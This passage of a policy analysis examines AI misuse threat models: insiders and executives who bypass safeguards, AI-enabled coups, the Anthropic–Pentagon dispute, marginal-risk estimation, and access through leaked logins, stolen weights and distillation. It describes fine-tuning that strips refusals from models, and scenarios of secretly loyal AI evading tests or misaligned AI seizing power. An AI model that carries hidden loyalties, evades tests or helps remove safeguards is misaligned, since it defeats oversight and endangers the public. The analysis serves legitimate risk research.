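Most attacker profiles describe an outsider who has to get past a model's safeguards. But an employee of the developer may be able to switch those safeguards off. A chief executive can order someone else to do it, and a government may have bought a version with looser limits for its own systems. Refusals, account monitoring and vetted access do less to stop these actors, so a developer whose threat models include such actors needs other defences.

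### What authorised access changes

Developers use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that insiders then have a more capable model than the public does, often along with access to the company's code, training systems and model weights. Some can also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters, so they don't need to trick the model into answering.

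Zhang's attacker profiles do not include whether the attacker can run the model without its safeguards. A lone engineer at an AI company would probably fall in the second of his four infrastructure tiers, the same tier as a scientist who uses a university laboratory.

Delaney and colleagues propose a standard for reporting internal use to regulators. It covers two threat vectors, or sources of harm. One is autonomous misbehaviour, in which an AI system takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The other is the insider threat, in which employees or contractors misuse a model, steal it or maliciously modify it, perhaps for a foreign government or criminal group. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, a catastrophic attack or an unauthorised copy of the weights. For each vector, the developer reports on means, motive and opportunity. The table gives the main evidence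 about insiders.

| Factor | Question | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Could an insider do the harm with the model's help? | Tests on weapons and hacking tasks, compared with public models |
| Motive | Would an insider want to? | Background checks, records of security violations |
| Opportunity | Could an insider do it undetected? | Number of people with access to each version, logging, rules that require several people to approve sensitive operations |

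The evidence on motive is probably the weakest. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class vetting can't eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch. Numbers on access are more useful because an auditor can check them, for example if a company reports that 40 people can use its unfiltered model.

The insider part of the report would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing the monitoring could help an employee evade it. This is sensible, but it leaves the public dependent on the regulator's judgement. California and New York already require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, though neither state sets a minimum standard for these plans. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific and requires signatories to protect against insider threats.

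### A definition that leaves out the people in charge

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". This definition covers an engineer who secretly uses the company's model to design a weapon, but it might not cover a chief executive who orders the same work, because a company's leaders largely decide what it intends.

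The order doesn't fit their other three areas of risk either. It isn't misalignment, because the AI system is obeying. It isn't a mistake, because the harm is deliberate, and it isn't a structural risk, because one person is clearly at fault. Shah and colleagues say their areas are not exhaustive, so this is a gap in the scheme rather than a contradiction. They also want to limit how many people can unilaterally access model weights, which could restrain some executives, but they present this as a defence against theft.

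The 2018 definition by Brundage and colleagues avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on what the developer wanted.

### Anthropic's changing position on insiders

In 2025, Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The scope of the security standard for the third level, ASL-3, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2, in May 2025, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes this change as a minor revision to a footnote.

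Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. In its weapons scenarios, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. In its scenarios about automated AI research, the danger was sabotage by an AI system, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

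The argument about the number of employees is weak. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online could give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the mass access Anthropic was worried about.

In 2025, Anthropic said that protection against sophisticated insiders was unwarranted. By February 2026, it was giving a different reason for not providing it. In a risk report that Delaney and colleagues quote, it said that defending against these insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons may be true, but the second is much more worrying.

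Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, recommends far more. Its threshold for automated research applies once AI systems could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or once automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. A frontier developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls that stop all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from circumventing it.

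That is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unilaterally. At the same threshold, the company itself plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, including concerning behaviour by human insiders. It also plans to publish its findings, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer. The plan doesn't guarantee that the chief executive will be unable to break the rules.

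Anthropic separates the two because a developer that paused alone to meet a strict standard might fall behind less careful rivals. This is a better reason for delaying expensive security work than for leaving the chief executive unrestrained. A rule that nobody can run an unfiltered model without a colleague's approval would probably put a developer at little disadvantage, whatever its competitors did.

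Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay as needed until it can make a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations, presumably including the one on insiders. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, see the report afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

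### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, treat people at the top as the main threat. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters, even in established democracies. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems will surpass the best human experts in fields that are critical for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.
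2. These systems could do work for which a ruler now needs the cooperation of many people.
3. A few leaders could control the systems, because the AI is openly loyal to them, because it is secretly loyal to them, or because nobody else has access to anything as powerful.
4. Those leaders could use the systems to increase their power until they were able to stage a coup.

The evidence on AI's abilities is uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity. Hacking is relatively easy to test, but nobody can run a realistic trial of whether a model would plan a coup better than a general.

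The point about cooperation makes the argument specific to AI. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did the same jobs and obeyed one person, that check would disappear. One objection is that a coup needs physical force that a model can't supply, such as occupying a parliament building, so soldiers can still refuse until armies have large numbers of autonomous weapons.

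*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power: subverting an existing military, building a private AI-controlled force, and "autocratisation", in which an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. Force matters less on some of these routes than on others. An elected leader who already commands the police and the civil service would need much less new hardware than a company building its own army.

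The simplest way to control AI systems is to make them openly loyal to a particular person or group. For example, a head of state could replace officials with AI that follows orders whether or not they are legal. Secret loyalty is harder to arrange, because someone would have to train a model to favour, say, one executive, and hide this well enough for the model to pass its tests and for the military to deploy it. Many engineers would have to miss it or stay quiet. This would be less of an obstacle if AI did most of the research, because fewer people would see each step.

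Exclusive access requires a large lead over other companies. If several companies have similar models, a plotter will face opponents with equally good AI. But a lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research, and senior staff could also keep their company's strongest model from their colleagues.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI, because a misaligned one might take power for itself. This could deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempt by a reckless one even more dangerous. Most leaders presumably wouldn't attempt a coup even if they could, but the risk exists if even a few would, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

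The scenario is hard to fit into a frontier safety framework, even if every step is right. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a bloodless coup might not qualify. A capability test can show that a model is good at hacking, but it can't show who will be giving the model orders.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Sharing adds risk, however, because each additional group with access to a powerful hacking model could misuse it or have it stolen.

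### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company can also limit what a government does with its model. Such limits make some abuses harder but give the company a say in how the state acts. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have fought over such limits for most of 2026.

The military was already using Claude in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that in February Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), drawing on CNBC, describes the restrictions more narrowly, as covering fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Department wanted access for "all lawful purposes". In March it designated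 Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department.

The Department's case in court was mainly about reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Department argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says the Department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that purpose is a risk to the supply chain. But he describes Anthropic's terms as excluding weapons development and battlefield management, which is much broader than the two limits in the news reports.

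Anthropic says the Pentagon was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety. It also argues that other American companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

Two courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) compares them.

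| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Was the Department retaliating for public criticism? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result for Anthropic | Won | Lost |

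The California judge, Rita Lin, did not require the Department to keep buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she distinguished between choosing another supplier, which is lawful, and using security powers to punish a company for saying no.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning has more serious consequences for threat models. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. If a developer treats a government customer as a possible misuser and trains its model to refuse certain requests, the government may now be able to treat that safeguard as a security risk. The ruling gives any company that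 wants defence contracts a strong financial reason to leave out such limits, though it doesn't forbid them.

The two disputed uses also matter to the coup argument, because autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and mass surveillance could expose opponents before they organise. A limit to "lawful purposes" gives little protection against a leader who can change the law. However, Anthropic's executives are unelected and could relax their terms at any time. Buying from several providers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would stop one company from controlling the military's AI, but it would also make it easier for a government to replace a company that refused.

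The dispute shows a further problem with defining misuse by the developer's intent. If the Department used Claude for domestic mass surveillance against Anthropic's terms, that would probably be misuse under Google DeepMind's definition. If Anthropic gave in and signed the contract, the same surveillance would no longer be misuse, although the people under surveillance would be no better off.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.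 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Department can still exclude Claude from its contracts under FASCSA.

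## Estimating how much harm a model adds

To estimate the yearly harm from one type of attacker, an analyst multiplies four numbers: how many such attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Adding up the types gives a total:

expected yearly harm = Σ (number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success)

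The Σ means "add up over all types of attacker". A model's marginal risk is this total in a world with the model, minus the total in a world without it.

### An invented comparison

The figures below are made up. In one route to harm, five groups each try once a year to bring down a national power grid. In the other, 200,000 fraudsters each approach 10,000 people a year. The model makes both kinds of attacker slightly more successful.

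| | Grid attack | Mass fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 5 | 200,000 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 1 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Damage per success | $50 billion | $3,000 |
| Expected yearly harm without the model | $250 million | $3 billion |
| Expected yearly harm with the model | $750 million | $3.6 billion |
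| Harm the model adds | $500 million | $600 million |

The fraud adds more expected harm, but only the grid attack would count under a test based on single incidents. A successful grid attack does $50 billion of damage, well above the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk, while an average fraudster takes $18,000 a year even with the model's help.

The two kinds of loss also differ in timing. With the model, there is about a 1.5% chance each year that at least one group brings down the grid, so decades could pass before a sudden loss of $50 billion. The extra fraud happens every year, and banks and developers can notice it and respond. That is a reason to take stricter precautions against the grid attack, but the extra $600 million lost to fraud is still a harm.

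Small changes like these are very hard to measure. An experiment would need roughly 860,000 attempts with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in successful fraud from 0.05% to 0.06%. The grid attack is attempted only five times a year, which is too few to show whether the true chance of success with the model is 0.3% or 0.2%. The added harm would be half as large at 0.2%.

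The example changes only the chance of success. A model could also increase the number of attackers, how often each one tries, or the damage from each success. Because the four factors multiply, a 20% rise in each would roughly double the expected harm, while a test that measured only the chance of success would show a 20% increase.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Much of the early debate about marginal risk concerned open-weight models. Some researchers warned that these models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others replied that anyone could find the same information online. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for making such arguments more precise. For each kind of misuse, the analyst should:

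1. identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters and laws
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences
5. judge how easily people could defend against anything new
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

The method fits the formula well, though it doesn't require numbers. Defences lower the chance of success or the damage, and some work equally well against old and new tools. For example, an email filter that recognises a scam can block it whether a person or a model wrote it.

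Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 using older techniques. But users can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no special skill can then use it, often on an ordinary laptop. They concluded that open models added considerable risk and that defending against that risk would be hard.

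It reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no known case of an attacker successfully using an open model for this purpose. This conclusion, from February 2024, assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI's recent claims about Astra's hacking ability cast doubt on that assumption, although Astra is not an open-weight model. Analysts therefore have to repeat such assessments as models improve.

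The same researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. A lack of evidence for added risk doesn't show that the added risk is small. A developer who assumed it did could release an open-weight model and discover the harm when it was too late to withdraw the model.

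The method's creators acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of releasing a model and can't assess a risk that nobody has thought of.

### Which world to compare with

"Without the model" could mean a world with no AI, a world with the AI of an earlier year, or today's world with every model except the new one. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses the tools of 2021 as an example baseline, which is close to a world without advanced AI.

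Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons uses a later date. A footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, where a team would still have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Other approaches compare a model with current competing models, as NIST's draft guidance allows. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats an open-weight model's added risk as minimal if the model only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also warns that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because users can retrain the model afterwards.

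Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI compared them with other open models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the larger gpt-oss model did about as well as open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on questions about practical biology. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, so a similar score on one test doesn't necessarily mean that a model adds no risk.

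Comparing a model with its rivals can be a reasonable way to estimate how much harm it adds. If an equally capable open-weight model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another won't take the ability away from anyone. The comparison is less fair if the rival's model runs only on its developer's servers, has working safeguards and can be withdrawn.

The larger problem comes when every developer makes the same comparison. Suppose, in the invented example, that each new model makes a grid attack 10% more likely to succeed than the best existing model does, and that every company considers 10% acceptable. After twelve releases, the chance of success has risen from 0.1% to about 0.31% (0.1% × 1.1¹²). Expected yearly harm has more than tripled, from $250 million to about $785 million, although no single release has added more than about $71 million and each company can truthfully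 say that its model made little difference.

Testers could measure the whole increase with a fixed baseline, but it gets harder to apply over time. They can't easily find people in 2026 who still work as they did in 2023, and they have to guess how attackers would have managed without the models released since.

Another solution is to set a ceiling on total risk, which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call a risk tolerance in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They warn that risk could keep rising without one. They would eventually express it as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time, but their near-term example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US aviation regulator sets a much stricter limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

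A ceiling has to cover the whole industry. If twelve developers each allowed a 10% yearly chance of such an attack, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be about 72%. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the level through a democratic process, as they do for aircraft. Competition makes it hard for one company to keep to a ceiling alone. For this reason, Anthropic in 2026 dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever other developers did.

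### Two trials with novices

Researchers can measure part of the added harm by giving some people access to a model and comparing them with people who have only the internet. Two such studies on biology, both from February 2026, had very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave about half of them, chosen at random, access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus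 commonly used in research.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant in the full group either. The clearest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet. The researchers later pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

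The trial is weak evidence that models don't help. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks, but far fewer did. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models also got further through the work, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

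The main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the chance of success to a rise of about 2.6 times. In the invented grid attack, a rise of that size would have added $400 million a year in expected harm. A trial can therefore find no significant effect without ruling out large expected harm, if the attack would be destructive enough.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer tasks, and most did only one. After adjustment for differences among participants, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

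The study describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but the range it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was closer to 3.4 times as high. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so better models can't explain the gap between their results. The most obvious difference is that one study used written tests and the other used laboratory work. A novice who copies a correct answer from a chatbot scores as well on a written test as one who understands it, and models working alone often beat the novices they were helping. In a laboratory, someone still has to keep cells alive and free of contamination. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most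 helpful resource, perhaps because videos demonstrate manual techniques.

Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. In the laboratory, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. People with access to models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to request the right ones. The central result counted only people who succeeded at all three tasks, so help with growing cells didn't change the result for someone who couldn't assemble the DNA.

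The choice of baseline can change how much a model appears to help. In the computer study, the models' advantage disappeared on a long virology task for which both groups received the scientific paper describing the method. People with models scored 53.4%, and people without them scored 58.2%. This result is less reliable because the instructions accidentally omitted something and the models sometimes refused to help, but the researchers suggest that the paper removed the need to search for the method, which is where models might have helped most.

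The laboratory trial is more relevant to whether novices could produce a virus, and the computer study to whether they could plan the work. Neither covers a whole attack. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Zhang and colleagues say the effect on laboratory work is still an open question. Both studies help estimate part of the chance of success in the formula, but neither estimates how many people would try. Their results also can't be extrapolated to 2026 models, which are considerably more capable.

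### A cyber-risk model with all four factors

SaferAI, which also graded companies' safety frameworks, has tried to estimate the whole formula for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from amateurs who redirect companies' invoice payments to a leading state that steals weapons designs. For each, it estimates yearly economic losses if attackers used little or no AI, based on data on past attacks and advice from security experts.

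They calculated an attack's chance of success by breaking it into the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and multiplying together the chance of completing each tactic once the previous one had succeeded. Because the chances multiply, a small improvement at every step can raise the overall chance a lot. If an attack has five necessary steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. Raising each step to 90% raises the overall success rate to 59%.

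The researchers then linked these factors to test results from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, they asked nine security experts questions such as how many more gangs would attack, and how often they would succeed, if a model could solve a puzzle of a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then revised these answers after discussing them with the others.

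Each expert had to provide about 50 estimates for that scenario, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for every factor and multiplies the values together to produce a range of possible losses instead of a single number.

The AI of late 2025 raised estimates of expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanations suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers also found that Claude's ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which artificially lowered the averages.

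These numbers are very uncertain. On the one scenario that both the human experts and Claude assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This disagreement is a serious problem for estimates of diffuse harm, which depend heavily on the number of attackers.

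The benchmarks don't fit every scenario either. The largest increase from late-2025 AI was in the amateurs' invoice fraud, partly because models write good personalised emails, but neither benchmark tests that skill. The risk model assumes that attackers can get around all safeguards, leaves out new defences, and counts only economic losses. It also works poorly for attacks that nobody attempts today, because multiplying a baseline of zero attackers by any increase still gives zero, so the analyst has to guess the new number.

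Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but argue that publishing them still helps because critics can dispute a particular estimate, such as the number of gangs, rather than whether the risk is "high". The method also counts losses from many small attacks, which a capability threshold based on one catastrophe would miss.

It is weaker on rare disasters, because experts struggle to include them in an estimated average. The researchers suggest that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a certain amount. That measure would change which risks rank highest. With the invented figures above, the model raises the chance of losing more than $10 billion in a year to grid attacks from about 0.5% to 1.5%. The chance of losing that much to the fraud stays close to zero, because its losses are fairly steady at $3.6 billion.

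## Harm through customers, copies and other developers' models

An attacker who isn't the developer's customer can still reach a model's abilities through another firm's product, a leaked login, a rival's model distilled from the original, or a copy of the weights. What the developer can see and stop depends on the route.

| Route | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
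| A firm builds a product on the hosted model | Requests from the firm's account, usually not who typed them | It can filter requests, restrict the firm or close its account |
| Someone gets in through a contractor | Activity under the contractor's login | It can cancel the login once it notices |
| A rival distils the hosted model | The rival's training queries, if it recognises them | It can block more queries, but can't withdraw the rival's finished model |
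| A thief takes the weights | Possibly the theft | Very little after the theft |
| Anyone downloads open weights | Copies that people share publicly | Very little after release |

### A business that builds on the model

A firm that sells a product built on a model usually knows more about its users than the model's developer does. For example, a company that sells a marketing product can check whether a new client is a real business, and it may notice if a client is writing to strangers while posing as a bank.

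François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, describe such firms as often the last link in putting safety policies into practice. They say this link can be weak because a firm that uses an open model has to assemble its own protection from tools that overlap or don't work together. A hosted model usually comes with some protection, such as filters on what users type and what the model answers. Where regulation is unsettled, a firm's main motive for adding protection to an open model is often its reputation, so an obscure firm has little reason to do it.

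The developer of a hosted model can check who its business customers are and look for suspicious patterns across many requests. These patterns are harder to find when a customer's account mixes requests from criminals and honest users, and closing the account would cut off every user. The developer could ask the customer to attach an anonymous code for each user to its requests, which would let the developer block one person without shutting down the product.

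Some developers also let customers retrain a hosted model on their own data, and researchers have used this service to remove a model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites such an attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and argues that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness. Closed models do share the weakness, but the developer of a hosted model can inspect the customer's training data, test the retrained model and delete it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that nobody can reverse the removal.

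### Leaked access and stolen weights

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, but a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached the model on the first day. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, they used access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor. A developer that limits a model to vetted users therefore also depends on its contractors to guard their logins. But Anthropic still had the weights, so it could cut off the intruders and, if its logs were good enough, find out what they had asked.

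Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer has no such options, and a safety case that relies on filters and monitoring no longer applies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal syndicates but not a well-resourced state. It says some of Anthropic's measures already fit the fourth level, and recommends at least that level for any internal model that poses more risk than its developer's best public model.

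Those internal models include versions that a developer has deliberately made dangerous in order to test what an attacker could do with the weights. However, an attacker would particularly want to steal these versions.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the larger model by retraining it as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a copy whose owner has removed the refusals.

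"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of $1 million or more. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch. The paper does not specify how many people are involved or how long they have.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained two specialised versions, one on biology data and web searching and the other on 264 hacking puzzles. It compared both with o3, an OpenAI model below the High threshold in both fields, and also compared the biology version with leading open models.

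| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of retraining | Large on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Small, and within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four main tests, worse on three | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open models | Generally the best, but usually by little | No comparison |
| Main weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Attacking a whole simulated network, where it always failed without hints |

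OpenAI concluded that even a well-equipped attacker couldn't raise gpt-oss to High in either field, and that releasing it would add little to the risk from existing open models. If anything, the comparison overstated the added risk, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, and few attackers would have training methods as good as OpenAI's.

However, an attacker might have done better than Wallace and colleagues, who used fairly simple tools and whose hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't restore the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They estimated that gpt-oss would reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 tries at each one. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed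 attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

The retrained model may also have been only slightly below the High threshold in biology. It was about as capable as o3, and OpenAI had already released a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, that it treated as High.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method, which is more than most developers have done. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was one of the reviewers, describes the scope of its review as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 working days. The review could therefore improve the tests for weapons and hacking,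 but it wasn't designed to cover whether OpenAI should also have tested for fraud.

### What researchers have learned since

Safeguards in open weights are still easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove them in minutes. Researchers have tried to build models that resist retraining, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. The attacker OpenAI assumes could easily do that much training.

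The evidence on filtering training data is more mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that removing dangerous material can work much better than defences added later. But OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology material in several of gpt-oss's datasets, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of biological ability compared with o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. These results are compatible, because halving the material on a subject is different from removing its most dangerous parts. They suggest that a developer should test the finished model before assuming its filter has worked.

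People can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which well-meaning users did this while adapting a model for their own purposes. A firm might retrain an open model to answer questions about its products and unknowingly make it less likely to refuse a criminal's requests. The original developer wouldn't know that the firm had changed the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people may study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. The developer of a closed model could therefore face new attacks because another developer released its model's weights.

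The most important change since 2025 is that the best models have become better at hacking. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it considered every leading model well below High in cybersecurity, but thirteen months later it rated Astra Critical. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that gap holds, an open model with hacking ability similar to Astra's could appear in 2027.

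The gpt-oss test would still be useful for such a model, but it would probably produce the opposite result, and the developer might have to withhold the weights. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High. They also said developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Governments haven't settled when to intervene. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that a 2024 US government review found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. *Beyond the Binary* says that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. It adds that, with so little tracking, people might discover a dangerous threshold only after a model past it had been released and misused.

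### Distillation by a rival

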